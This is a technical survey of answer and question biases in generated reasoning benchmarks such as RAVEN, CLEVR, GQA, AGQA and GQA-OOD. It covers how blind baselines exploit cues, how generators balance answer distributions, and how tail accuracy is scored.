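Suppose there are five shapes. Triangles are correct in 40% of items and each other shape in 15%, and the generator draws the alternative evenly from the remaining four. The probability that the triangle is correct and the square is the alternative is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the probability of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. When the options show triangles and squares, the triangle is therefore correct 73% of the time. Over all items, a guesser who prefers triangles gets the shape right 62.5% of the time, and scores 15.6% if they guess the size and colour at random. If all three attributes are equally skewed, the score is 24.4%, nearly twice the chance level of 12.5%.

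A guesser can beat chance even when every value is correct equally often. Suppose there are six sizes, each equally likely to be correct, and the alternative is the next size up or down, chosen at random. If size 1 is correct, the alternative is always size 2, because size 1 has only one neighbour. If size 2 is correct, the alternative is size 1 only half of the time. When the options show sizes 1 and 2, size 1 is therefore correct in two cases out of three. The same happens at the other end of the range, so a guesser who always picks the extreme size when it appears gets the size right 58.3% of the time instead of 50%. A generator avoids both this bias and the one from uneven answer frequencies if it draws the pair of values first, tosses a coin to decide which is correct, and then builds a grid to match.

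Another leak involves the grid, so a test with only the options can't detect it. Suppose each row contains a triangle, a circle and a square, and the alternative to the correct square is a pentagon. No pentagon appears in the grid, so a model can reject it without finding the rule. If the alternative size and colour are also absent from the grid, this check identifies the answer. Drawing the alternatives from values in the grid removes the cue, but a model can still find the answer by counting. The eight visible figures include three triangles, three circles and only two squares, so the missing figure should be a square. It is debatable whether such counting is a shortcut or another way of applying the rule. A designer can measure how much these cues reveal by giving a probe the options and a list of the values in the grid, without their positions.

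### Growing the set one option at a time

RAVEN-FAIR, another corrected version, starts with the correct answer and adds one option at a time. It makes each new option by changing one attribute of an option already in the set, which may be the correct answer or an earlier distractor. Some distractors are therefore two or more changes away from the correct answer, which no longer has to be the option that shares the most attribute values with the others.

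The correct answer is still more likely to be near the centre than an option added late, because it has been available for copying since the start. The size of this advantage can be calculated for an idealised version in which every existing option is equally likely to be copied, and a guesser can see which pairs consist of an option and its copy with one change, but not which came first. Lines drawn between these pairs join the eight options into a tree. The best guess is an option whose removal would leave no connected group of more than four.

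The correct answer fails this test if one of its branches contains five, six or seven options. These cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, so it passes 49.0% of the time. In a quarter of all sets, it has a branch of exactly four options and one other option also passes, so the guesser has to choose between the two at random. Half of those guesses are wrong, which reduces the blind score to 49.0 − 12.5 = 36.5%.

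This number is an upper bound, as long as the choice of new values doesn't hint at the answer. The lines are harder to see in real items. For example, two distractors that change the colour of the same figure also differ from each other only in colour. Even so, the method can leave a cue that the bisection tree removes completely.

### Seeing the options together or separately

A model that scores each option against the grid without seeing the other options can't determine which values are most common, so it can't use them to choose an answer.

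Many of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, are paraphrases of one another, so the correct answer is often the odd one out. According to TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* (2025) explains that the benchmark's creators originally compared the probabilities a model assigned to each answer separately. Other people later began to show models all the answers at once, which made it possible to look for the odd one out. The creators responded with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer, since neither of two options can be the odd one out.

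They also concluded that existing models had made little use of the shortcut, because nearly all of them scored higher on the two-option version. This is weak evidence, since random guesses are also more likely to be right with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. The shortcut could therefore add up to 12 points to its five-option score without raising it above the two-option score.

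*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to RAVEN's to generate wrong image captions, replacing exactly one object, attribute or relation in a true caption. In one part of the test, the true caption appears with four wrong ones. If the replacements fall on different words, the true caption is the one with the most common word at every position. The fifteen models could not use this pattern in the published evaluation because the researchers scored each caption against the image separately. A model given all five captions in one prompt could use it.

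Gandhi and colleagues balanced their data until three text-only models performed at chance. Those models rate each caption separately, for qualities such as plausibility and fluency, so they could not have detected that a vote across the options reveals the answer. A probe for this kind of artifact has to take all the options as input together.

### How redesigned options change the scores

A redesign of Visual7W, a set of questions about photographs, shows how much distractors can matter. People wrote the original distractors after seeing the question and the correct answer but not the photograph. In *Being Negative but Constructively*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2017) trained a small neural network on only the original answer options, and it picked the correct one out of four 52.9% of the time.

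Much of this came from how often each answer was correct and how often it was a distractor. An answer that was correct somewhere in the training set served as a distractor 7.2 times on average, compared with 10.7 times if all distractors had been drawn evenly from the pool of correct answers. A rule based only on these two counts scored 48.7%. This shortcut works even if a model scores each option separately. A matrix generator would create the same problem if it used some colours mainly for distractors.

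Chao and colleagues replaced the three distractors with six. Three were correct answers to similar questions about other photographs, and three to other questions about the same photograph. They then retrained their network on different parts of the input.

| Information available | Original, four options | Redesigned, seven options |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 25.0 | 14.3 |
| Options | 52.9 | 17.7 |
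| Options and photograph | 62.4 | 23.6 |
| Options and question | 58.2 | 37.8 |
| Everything | 65.7 | 52.0 |
| Everything (people) | 88.4 | 84.1 |

The chance levels differ, so Cohen's kappa gives a fairer comparison. The options-only score fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while the score with everything visible fell from 0.54 to 0.44. People's score fell only from 0.85 to 0.81, so they could still answer most of the redesigned questions. Adding the photograph and question now raises the options-only score by 34.3 percentage points, up from 12.8.

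Both types of distractor were necessary. When Chao and colleagues used only answers about the same photograph, a network given the question and options scored 84.1%, and adding the photograph did not improve its score. These distractors removed one shortcut but introduced another, since a model can reject "blue" and "in the park" without looking if the question asks which animal is running. Even with both types of distractor, the network scored 37.8% without the photograph. Using the question to reject all three distractors about the same photograph and then guessing among the other four options would give only 25%, so the wording must have revealed more than which distractors were about the same photograph.

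The options in the two-option TruthfulQA also often reveal the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It scored 83% on the two-option version, where chance is 50%, because removing the vote had left other differences between the true and false answers. Training matters here too. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, the same model scored 23% from the options alone with prompting and 41% after training.

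## Question bias in CLEVR, a synthetic visual benchmark

The wording of a question can reveal its answer even when a benchmark has no answer options. Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR's generator to limit this question-conditional bias, then used blind models to check how much remained. CLEVR has 100,000 computer-drawn images of simple objects and almost a million questions about them, such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?"

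### How the generator writes a question

Each image starts as a list of three to ten objects in random positions. Each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. Software turns the list into a picture. Every question has a matching program of simple steps that computes the answer from the same list. For "How many red things are there?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them.

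The questions come from 90 families, each with one program that has slots to fill and about four ways of wording it. Most slots can stay empty, so "the large red metal cube" can also be "the cube" or "the thing". The generator's documentation, *CLEVR Question Generation*, describes rules that stop a question from containing its own answer. One rule prevents "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" Another requires the two groups in a comparison to differ, which prevents "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?"

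Most ways of filling the slots produce bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. It is degenerate if the picture contains only one cube, because the phrase about the sphere is unnecessary. Some families have as many as 19 slots, so trying random combinations would take far too long. The generator instead uses a depth-first search, filling the slots step by step and checking each partial question against the list of objects. If the picture has no sphere, the generator can rule out every question about "the sphere" at once.

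The last step is rejection sampling, which makes the answers within each family roughly equally common. Johnson and colleagues balanced each family separately because questions in the same family share their wording.

### What the blind baselines found

Johnson and colleagues trained two models that had no access to the images. One answers each question with the most common training answer for that type of question. The other is an LSTM, a neural network that processes the question word by word. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of the best model in the study that used the images.

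| Question type | Most frequent answer | LSTM, text only | Best model with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 50 | 50 | 87 |
| Colour | 12 | 13 | 81 |
| Material | 49 | 51 | 88 |
| Shape | 33 | 33 | 85 |
| Is there any…? | 50.2 | 61.1 | 71.1 |
| How many…? | 34.6 | 41.7 | 52.2 |
| Equal numbers? | 51 | 63 | 60 |
| Fewer? | 52 | 73 | 82 |
| More? | 50 | 71 | 74 |
| All questions | 41.8 | 46.8 | 68.5 |

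The balancing worked for questions about a single attribute. Both blind models scored about as well as random guessing among the two sizes, eight colours, two materials or three shapes. They also scored about 50% on questions that ask whether two objects share an attribute.

The other question types have a clear bias. The LSTM scored 11 percentage points higher than the most-frequent-answer baseline on existence questions, and 21 points higher on questions about whether one group is smaller than another. Much of this bias doesn't show in the overall score, because the three kinds of number comparison make up only 8% of the benchmark.

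The best image-reading model scored 74% on "more" questions, which is well above chance but only three points above the LSTM's 71% without any image. On "equal" questions, no image-reading model beat the LSTM.

### Why existence questions are still predictable

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the number of filters in a question helps predict its answer. A filter is a condition that an object has to meet, so "red cube" has two and "large red cube" has three. More filters make it less likely that any object meets them all, so the answer is more likely to be "no".

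Balancing each family does not prevent this. Suppose a family has 1,000 questions with one filter, 700 of which have the answer "yes", and 1,000 questions with three filters, 300 of which have the answer "yes". Half of all the answers are "yes", so always giving the same answer scores 50%. But a guesser who answers "yes" to the one-filter questions and "no" to the three-filter questions is right 700 times in each group, a score of 70%.

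Balancing the answers separately for each number of filters would remove this pattern. The sampler could keep 300 questions for each answer in each group, which leaves 1,200 of the original 2,000. The guesser would then score 50%, unless something else in the wording predicted the answer.

The generator's own quality checks can also make "no" more likely for detailed descriptions. The paper's first author posted a version of the question-writing script on GitHub, under the account jcjohnson. To ask whether any cubes are to the right of the sphere, this script starts with a description that fits at least one object in the picture. If everything that fits the description is to the right of the sphere, the relation makes no difference, and the script limits such cases to at most about a tenth of the options.

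If only one object fits the description, the relation makes no difference whenever the answer is "yes". The check against unnecessary phrases removes these questions, so most of the remaining ones have the answer "no". Now suppose four objects fit, and each is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In one of the sixteen possible arrangements, all four are on the right and the relation makes no difference. The answer is "yes" in fourteen of the other fifteen. Detailed descriptions fit fewer objects, so the check strengthens the link between detail and "no".

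The baseline results are consistent with this explanation. The LSTM scored 66% on existence questions with one spatial relation, but 58% on those with one relation such as "the same size as". The two kinds of question differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

Number comparisons probably have a similar problem. A long description usually fits fewer objects than a short one, so the answer to "Are there fewer large red metal cubes than spheres?" is likely to be "yes". Johnson and colleagues explain the LSTM's gains on these questions this way.

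### Why counts are hard to balance

Counting questions have eleven possible answers, from zero to ten, but high counts are rare. If each object is equally likely to be a cube, sphere or cylinder, a picture with ten objects has exactly three cubes about 26% of the time and ten cubes about once in 59,000 pictures. A sampler that required equal numbers of every answer would have to discard almost everything it generated. Johnson and colleagues therefore designed their sampler to make the numbers more equal without requiring them to match.

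The posted script shows how weak that push can be. It has two rules for rejecting a question:

- The answer's count so far is more than 1.1 times the second-highest count for any answer in the family.
- The count is more than five times the median count, where the script treats any median below 5 as 5.

The first rule works well for yes-or-no questions, because keeping the counts of the two most common answers close balances the whole family. It is much less effective when there are eleven possible answers. If 0, 1 and 2 each make up a third of the answers, the two highest counts are equal, so the rule rejects nothing.

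The second rule should limit this imbalance, but it doesn't apply until an answer has appeared 26 times. By default, the script resets its counts every 250 pictures. With ten questions per picture and 90 families, a family receives about 28 questions before each reset, so the rule would hardly ever apply. If Johnson and colleagues used similar settings for the released data, this would help explain why the most frequent answer is right 35% of the time.

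Newer generators still have this problem. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) generated questions about coloured shapes on a grid for *GridVQA-X*. The yes-or-no answers are nearly balanced, but the answer is 1 for 37.2% of one group of counting questions. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of fitting many objects that meet several spatial conditions onto a small grid.

### Skipping part of the question

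A model can also use the image but skip some of the reasoning. For example, an image might contain a grey cylinder and two brown cubes, with only one cube behind the cylinder. "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" is a valid question, because "the cube" alone could mean either cube. But both cubes are brown, so a model can answer correctly without working out which one is behind the cylinder.

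Johnson and colleagues call the simpler version, "What color is the cube?", the effective question. It is the shortest program they can get by removing steps from the original without changing the answer for that picture. A shortened program that refers to several objects returns the values for all of them. This one returns only "brown", so the answer is unchanged. Without the step that selects cubes, it would return both brown and grey, so that step has to stay.

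The accuracy of the 2016 models on attribute questions fell as the number of steps in the effective question rose, but depended little on the number of steps in the full question. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models struggled with long chains of reasoning. The result also suggests that many long questions were easy because the models could skip part of them, although it doesn't prove that they did.

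A simplified calculation shows how much a model can gain this way. Suppose a picture has two cubes whose colours are random and independent, and a question uses a spatial relation to ask about one of them. A model that ignores the relation and picks either cube is right whenever their colours match, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is right half the time:

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56.25%.

For material, which has only two values, the same method scores 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. A blind model would score 12.5% on the colour questions and 50% on the material questions, the same as random guessing. Testing a blind model can't reveal this shortcut, because the question doesn't specify which colours or materials are in the picture.

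### Using absolute position

Another shortcut is to use an object's position in the image instead of its relation to another object. One CLEVR question asks about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. In that picture, a model can look for a purple cube in the front half of the image and ignore the sphere.

This often works because an object on the right side of the image is probably to the right of most other objects. Suppose a cube and a sphere have independent, evenly distributed horizontal positions, and the question is whether the cube is to the right of the sphere. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely, so a blind model scores 50%. A model that answers "yes" when the cube is in the right half of the image and "no" otherwise scores 75%.

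Johnson and colleagues found the questions that allow this shortcut by replacing the spatial relations in each question's program with absolute positions. "Right of the sphere" became "in the right half of the image", for example, and if the answer stayed the same, the question allowed the shortcut. Without these questions, their best model did significantly worse on attribute questions that involved spatial relations. On the remaining counting questions, no model beat the text-only LSTM, and on the remaining existence questions, none did better than always giving the most frequent answer. They concluded that the models relied on absolute position instead of learning what the relations meant. The removed questions may have been easier in other ways too, but the results on counting and existence questions give little sign of spatial reasoning.

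### Finding and blocking shortcuts that use the image

Benchmarks based on photographs also have shortcuts that combine the question with the image. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the training data of VQA v2, a large set of questions about photographs, for simple rules that predict answers. One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training questions it matched. The rule fails when someone asks about a soccer field in the background.

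Of the 1.12 million rules found, about 90% combined words with objects in the image. That share exaggerates the importance of these rules, because there are many more possible combinations than single words or objects, and many of the rules overlap. But for about 92% of questions, the most reliable rule also combined the two.

CLEVR chooses its objects at random, so it has no equivalent of the link between rackets and tennis. Its image-based shortcuts work when a picture contains no objects that would lead them to a wrong answer, and a generator can add such objects. For a question about red squares to the left of a blue circle, Belsare and colleagues place other red squares outside that area. If the question has several spatial conditions, they also try to add objects that meet all but one of them, so that a model that ignores the remaining condition counts too many.

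Another version omits these extra objects, so counting every red square always gives the right answer. A model trained on that version scored 100% on it but only 49% on the version with the extra objects. It still scored 100% on questions without spatial relations, so the drop came from the relations it had learned to ignore.

The redesign made the shortcut less reliable but did not remove it, although Belsare and colleagues describe it as mathematically eliminated. In their measurements, ignoring the spatial relations gives the right answer 36% of the time in the redesigned data. In one group of counting questions with two conditions, ignoring one condition gives the right answer about 16% or 17% of the time. Extra objects cannot expose the shortcut in a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is already "yes".

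A designer can measure these shortcuts without training a model, because the generator has a list of the objects in every picture. They can answer every question with a program that ignores one relation or uses absolute positions, then record how often the answer stays the same.

### Later results on CLEVR

The 2016 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) reported 99.8% accuracy on CLEVR with a system that extracts a description of the scene from the image, turns the question into a program, and runs the program on that description. *CLOSURE* (2019) cites accuracies of 97% to 99% for the leading models of the time.

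Models that score this high can't be relying only on the shortcuts described here, which fail on many questions, but they may still rely on patterns that hold in both the training and test data. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), many models with near-perfect scores did much worse when the test swapped the colours of cubes and cylinders.

Model designs with similar CLEVR scores can also differ in what they can learn. Kuhnle and Copestake (2019), in *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, trained four designs on generated statements about spatial relations, such as "A red shape is above a blue shape." The best two reached about 77% and 74%, while the others scored at most five points above a simple baseline. On statements about the leftmost or lowest object, the best two reached about 97%. They trained every model from scratch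 on the new data, so these results compare what the designs can learn but do not show which shortcuts they used on CLEVR.

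## How GQA balances its answer distributions

CLEVR's generator picks the colour of every object at random, so when a question asks for the colour of a cube, no colour is a likelier answer than another. In photographs, most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden, which makes some answers easy to guess. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) adapted CLEVR's approach to 113,018 photographs. Hudson and Manning generated about 22.7 million questions and kept 1.7 million, partly to make the answers harder to guess.

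### Generating questions about photographs

GQA's generator works from scene graphs, which list the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "on" or "holding". The graphs come from Visual Genome, a collection of images that people annotated in their own words. Hudson and Manning merged synonyms, fixed typing errors and removed odd entries, which left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations.

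Hudson and Manning derived 274 of the generator's 524 templates from questions that people had written for an earlier dataset. The generator goes through a scene graph and fills in randomly chosen templates. An object slot can hold a longer description, so "the apple" can become "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator". As in CLEVR, every question has a matching program.

For questions with the answer "no", the generator uses plausible falsehoods, such as a girl eating ice cream when the image shows her eating cake. If the question were whether she was eating a bicycle, a model could answer without the image. The generator also avoids falsehoods that are too close to the truth, such as pink for an orange object.

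Annotators don't record everything in a photograph, so an apple may be in the picture but not in the graph. Hudson and Manning therefore ran object detectors before asking questions that depend on an object being absent or the only one of its kind. Still, *CHIRP* (2025) reports wrong reference answers for 9 of 100 randomly chosen GQA questions, which puts the true error rate between about 3% and 15%.

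Using photographs also limits how a designer can balance the answers. GQA can only discard questions whose answers are too common, because it can't produce a photograph of, say, a blue tomato. CLEVR's generator, by contrast, can draw another picture with whatever colours it needs.

### Global and local groups

Hudson and Manning give each question two labels based on its program. The global label is the type of answer, such as colour. The local label adds the main subject, as in "apple-color" or "table-material". They smooth the answer distribution within each global group first and then within each local group.

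The local step matters because balancing a broad group can leave its subgroups predictable, as with the number of filters in CLEVR's questions. If 90% of the apples are red and 90% of the bananas are yellow, the two colours can be equally common overall, but a guesser who knows the fruit can still score 90% by naming its usual colour.

### The smoothing procedure

The paper's supplement describes the procedure for one group of questions:

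1. Sort the answers from most to least common. Call their counts c₁, c₂ and so on, up to cₙ.
2. Treat the most common answer as the head and all the others as the tail. If the head is more than b times as large as the tail, discard questions from the head until it is not.
3. Move the next answer from the tail into the head, and repeat the comparison. Continue down the list.
4. While discarding, keep the ratio between each answer's count and the count of the answer just above it within a minimum and a maximum.

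At step i, the procedure therefore aims for

(c₁ + … + cᵢ) / (cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₙ) ≤ b.

The maximum in the fourth rule keeps the answers in the same order of frequency. The minimum keeps an answer from being vastly more common than the next most common one. Hudson and Manning discard questions by rejection sampling, as Johnson and colleagues did for CLEVR, but they deliberately choose a target distribution in which the answer counts are still unequal.

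In an invented group of 1,000 questions about the colour of apples, 700 answers are "red", 200 are "green" and 100 are "yellow". The paper gives no values for b or the two limits, so this example sets b to 1 and allows each answer to be at most two-thirds as common as the one ranked above it. The 700 red answers outnumber the other 300, so the sampler first keeps each red question with a probability of 3/7, which leaves about 300. Green is then about two-thirds as common as red.

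In the second step, red and green together have 500 questions and yellow has 100. Cutting red and green to a combined 100 would make yellow the most common answer, so the limit applies, and the sampler can cut green only to 150 and red only to 225.

| Stage | Red | Green | Yellow | Questions kept | Normalised entropy | Best blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 70% |
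| After the first step | 300 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 0.92 | 50% |
| After the second step | 225 | 150 | 100 | 475 | 0.95 | 47% |
| Equal counts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 1.00 | 33% |

The last column shows the score of someone who knows only that the question asks for an apple's colour. The first step removes 400 questions and lowers this score by 20 percentage points. Making the answer counts equal would lower the score further but, as with CLEVR's counting questions, could require discarding almost all the questions. If the original data also included five brown apples, only 20 questions would remain.

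### Entropy as a measure of balance

Entropy measures how evenly the answers in a group are spread. If p(a) is the share of questions with answer a, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

The entropy H has a maximum of log d, which it reaches when all d answers are equally common. Dividing H by log d gives the normalised entropy. With natural logarithms, H for the original apples is 0.80 and log 3 is 1.10, so the normalised entropy is 0.73.

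Hudson and Manning report that their balancing raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. The first cut to the apples raises it by only 26%, from 0.80 to 1.01. Normalised entropy can't exceed 1, so if the number of possible answers stayed the same, it was at most 1/1.72, or 0.58, before balancing. Three answers with shares of 80%, 15% and 5% are about that uneven. The paper doesn't give the values before and after, or say whether the figure covers all answers together or is an average over groups, so we can't tell from the 72% how close to even the final distribution is.

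Entropy also doesn't determine how well a guesser can do. Two equally common answers have a normalised entropy of 1. If one answer has a share of 50% and ten others have 5% each, the normalised entropy is 0.77. A guesser scores 50% in both cases. A designer who wants to limit guessing should therefore report the share of the most common answer as well as the entropy.

The smoothing accounts for only part of the reduction from 22.7 million questions to 1.7 million, because Hudson and Manning also removed questions that were too similar to others and adjusted the mix of question types. They then split the data, keeping all questions about one image in the same part.

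### What a blind model could still guess

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of people, the best model in the study (MAC), and the same two kinds of blind baseline as for CLEVR. The baseline that gives the most common answer now uses the most common answer in the question's local group. MAC was designed for questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Question type | Most common local answer | LSTM, text only | MAC, with the image | People |
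|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 17.0 | 22.7 | 38.9 | 87.4 |
| Two possible answers | 47.5 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 91.2 |
| – Is this true? | 58.8 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 90.1 |
| – Which of these two? | 26.6 | 57.2 | 70.6 | 94.3 |
| – Comparisons | 41.9 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 93.1 |
| – "And" or "or" | 50.1 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 88.5 |
| All questions | 31.3 | 41.1 | 54.1 | 89.3 |

The overall scores don't show how much more the image helped on open questions than on those with two possible answers. With the image, MAC scored 16 points higher than the LSTM on open questions but only two points higher on comparisons, where two other models with access to the images did slightly worse than the LSTM. People scored 89.3%, which may be close to the highest possible score because some reference answers are wrong.

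On open questions, a baseline that gave the most common answer in the global group scored 16.5%. The local baseline, which also used the main subject, scored only half a point higher. This suggests that few strong links between subjects and answers remained after smoothing, although a shortage of training questions in small groups could also have kept the local score low.

The rest of the question's wording still revealed a lot about the answer. On questions about whether something is in the picture, the most common local answer was right 54.0% of the time, while the LSTM scored 74.3% and MAC scored 81.5%. Hudson and Manning don't explain the gap between the two blind baselines, but the local label records only the answer type and main subjects, and the LSTM can also use the question's adjectives, relations and other objects. They found that MAC was more accurate on longer questions, and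 suggest that these may contain more cues.

It is hard to tell how much the smoothing reduced guessing, because the paper gives no blind score for the original 22.7 million questions. It does cite blind scores on VQA v2, whose creators tried to reduce bias by pairing similar pictures for which the same question has different answers. Blind models correctly answered 67% of the yes-or-no questions and 27% of the open ones in VQA v2. The LSTM's scores on GQA are only about five points lower, and the datasets differ in so many ways that even this gap may not come from the balancing.

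*ReasonVQA* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) did compare scores before and after a similar procedure. Its generator combines photographs with facts from Wikidata, an online database, to ask questions such as who designed a building. Twenty rounds of smoothing removed 26,100 of about 78,000 questions. None of the thirteen models tested with open answers lost more than 3.1 points, and GPT-4o went from 62.8% to 60.8%. These results don't show that the balancing was unnecessary, because the researchers didn't train the models on the benchmark before testing them, and models without that training can miss patterns in its answers.

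### Why Hudson and Manning kept some of the imbalance

Hudson and Manning could have made the answer distributions more even, but they wanted the benchmark to stay realistic. Their procedure makes red less dominant among apple colours but keeps it the most common. They also regard an educated guess as legitimate when no other information is available. They therefore criticise benchmarks such as VQA-CP, which deliberately gives the training and test sets different answer distributions and so may unfairly penalise a model for learning something true about the training data.

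This is a sensible choice if the aim is to predict how well a model will do on ordinary photographs. It is less suitable for testing whether a model looked at the apple, since saying "red" remains the best guess. One remedy is to keep the skewed data but score the rare answers separately, as Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) did in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*

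### AGQA's rule for video questions

*AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021) extended the approach to videos of everyday activities at home. The videos' scene graphs also record when actions start and end, so the generator can produce questions such as "What did they put down last before washing a dish?" The generator produced 192 million questions, and balancing reduced them to 3.9 million.

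AGQA treats the two kinds of question differently. When there are two possible answers, it makes them equally common within each narrow category, such as all questions about whether someone lay on a bed or the floor first. For open questions, it compares head and tail as GQA does, with these additions:

- It ignores the rarest answers, up to 5% of the questions in total.
- It stops discarding from the head if going further would change the order of frequency.
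- It repeats the whole process with a smaller b until the most common 20% of the answers account for at most 30% of the questions.

The researchers chose the last condition by trying different settings on many distributions. They wanted the smoothest result that didn't require deleting more than 90% of the questions.

Unlike an entropy target, this condition limits what a guesser can score. Suppose a group has ten answers, not counting any that the rule ignores, and the top two can make up at most 30% of the questions. The other eight then make up at least 70%, so the most common of them accounts for at least 8.75%. The second most common answer overall must account for at least as much, which leaves at most 21.25% for the top answer, compared with 10% if all ten were equally common.

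AGQA's balancing also targets models that skip part of a question. Often the last thing someone put down before washing a dish is also the last thing they put down in the whole video, so a model can ignore the dish. The procedure discards questions so that a phrase like "before washing a dish" changes the answer about as often as it doesn't. This makes shortcuts like the one Johnson and colleagues found in CLEVR less useful. There, a model could ignore a spatial relation and still answer correctly.

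### The need for narrower groups

Despite this balancing, the video model HCRN scored 47.4% with the videos and 47.0% when the researchers trained and tested it without them. On questions about whether something happened, the version without video scored 72.1%, although "yes" and "no" were equally common answers.

The choice of categories caused this. AGQA put "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?" in a category for all questions about holding a dish, and half of the answers in that category were "yes". But someone who opens a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, where people often hold dishes, so the mention of the refrigerator made "yes" more likely.

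*AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) narrowed the categories. The refrigerator question is now grouped with other questions about holding a dish before opening a refrigerator. For questions about the order of two events, the categories also depend on the question's program, which captures indirect descriptions such as "the object they were holding". Without video, HCRN's score on the questions about whether something happened fell to 50.1%. The researchers also changed several templates, but they attribute the drop to the balancing. No model without video scored above 51% on two-answer questions overall.

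The same caution applies to *FG-GraphBench* (2026), which also generates questions from scene graphs and reports that 49.05% of the answers to one type of question are "yes". A model can't score well on those questions by always giving the same answer, but AGQA's first version also had an even split and still contained exploitable patterns.

The narrowest possible categories would each contain a single question text. If each text had "yes" and "no" equally often, no model could beat 50% without the video. But the generator would have to ask the same question about enough different videos, and it may not find enough with the rarer answer. AGQA's original 192 million questions included more than 45 million distinct texts, so each text occurred only about four times on average. The balanced set shrank from 3.9 million questions in the first version to 2.27 million in the second.

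Open questions are harder to balance this way because they have many possible answers, and a narrow category may contain only a few of those answers. In AGQA 2.0, always giving the most common answer scored 13.1% on open questions, while the three models tested without video scored 29.5% to 31.6%. With the videos, the best of them scored only 36.3%.

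## GQA-OOD and the case for scoring rare answers separately

GQA's smoothing makes the distribution of answers in each local group, such as "apple-color", less uneven, but the most common answer stays the most common. Kervadec and colleagues argue that overall accuracy is misleading on such data because a model can score well by learning which answers are common, and its failures on rare answers hardly affect the total. They therefore built GQA-OOD, which scores common and rare answers separately. OOD stands for "out of distribution", which here means answers that are rare for their kind of question.

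An answer's rarity depends on what the question is about. Red is a common colour for a rose but a rare one for a violet, so GQA-OOD counts answers within local groups, not across all colour questions.

### Separating head and tail answers

GQA-OOD keeps GQA's balanced training set and changes only which validation and test questions count towards a score:

1. Sort the questions into GQA's local groups.
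2. Keep the groups whose answers have a normalised entropy below 0.9, where 1 would mean that all answers are equally common.
3. Work out the mean number of questions per answer in each group. An answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times that mean, and otherwise to the head.

Take an invented group of 100 questions about objects on walls:

| Answer | Questions | Part |
|---|---|---|
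| Picture | 50 | Head |
| Clock | 20 | Tail |
| Mirror | 15 | Tail |
| Shelf | 10 | Tail |
| Star | 5 | Tail |

The normalised entropy is 0.83, so the group stays in. The mean is 20 questions per answer, which puts the threshold at 24. A model that always answers "picture" scores 50% on the whole group, 100% on the head and 0% on the tail.

This definition of "tail" is broad, since it covers half of the questions here and includes an answer with a 20% share. Kervadec and colleagues also report results for stricter thresholds. At 0.3 times the mean, or six questions, only "star" would be in the tail.

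A group with two possible answers passes the entropy filter only if one answer accounts for more than about 68% of the group's questions. Open questions have more possible answers and tend to be less balanced, so they make up a larger part of GQA-OOD than of GQA.

The validation set has 51,045 questions, 17,163 of them in the tail. The test set has only 2,796 questions, with 1,063 in the tail and an average of six per group. If the counts come from the test questions themselves, some groups will look uneven by luck. Six yes-or-no questions with equally likely answers have a 19% chance of splitting five to one, which is uneven enough to pass the filter.

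### Checking that the tail score detects bias

To find out whether bias in the training data affects tail accuracy, Kervadec and colleagues trained the same model on the balanced GQA training set and on the unbalanced version. The model was BUTD, a 2018 design that detects the objects in a picture and gives more weight to those that seem relevant to the question. The unbalanced set is ten times larger, so they divided it into ten parts and averaged the results.

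| Validation questions | Balanced training | Unbalanced training | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.7 | 59.8 | 1.4% |
| Tail, main definition | 45.4 | 41.9 | 7.7% |
| Tail, stricter definition | 33.8 | 29.5 | 12.9% |
| Tail, rarest answers only | 24.6 | 18.3 | 25.7% |

The last column gives each difference as a share of the balanced model's score. In percentage points, the difference grows from 0.9 for all questions to 6.3 for the rarest answers. The effect of the training data is therefore much easier to see in the tail score than in total accuracy.

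A low tail score doesn't show why a model failed. Rare answers make up a smaller share of the unbalanced training data, so a model trained on it gets less practice at recognising a blue rose or a star on a wall. That could lower the model's tail score even if it never guessed.

### What the models scored

The next table gives test accuracy in per cent. The first two models don't take the image as input, but the other five, all from 2018 or 2019, do. LXMERT had the most pretraining, on about nine million image-question pairs.

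| Model | Head | Tail | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the global group | 24.1 | 17.8 | 6.3 |
| LSTM, text only | 34.8 | 24.0 | 10.8 |
| BUTD | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 |
| BAN4 | 51.9 | 47.2 | 4.7 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 | 6.9 |
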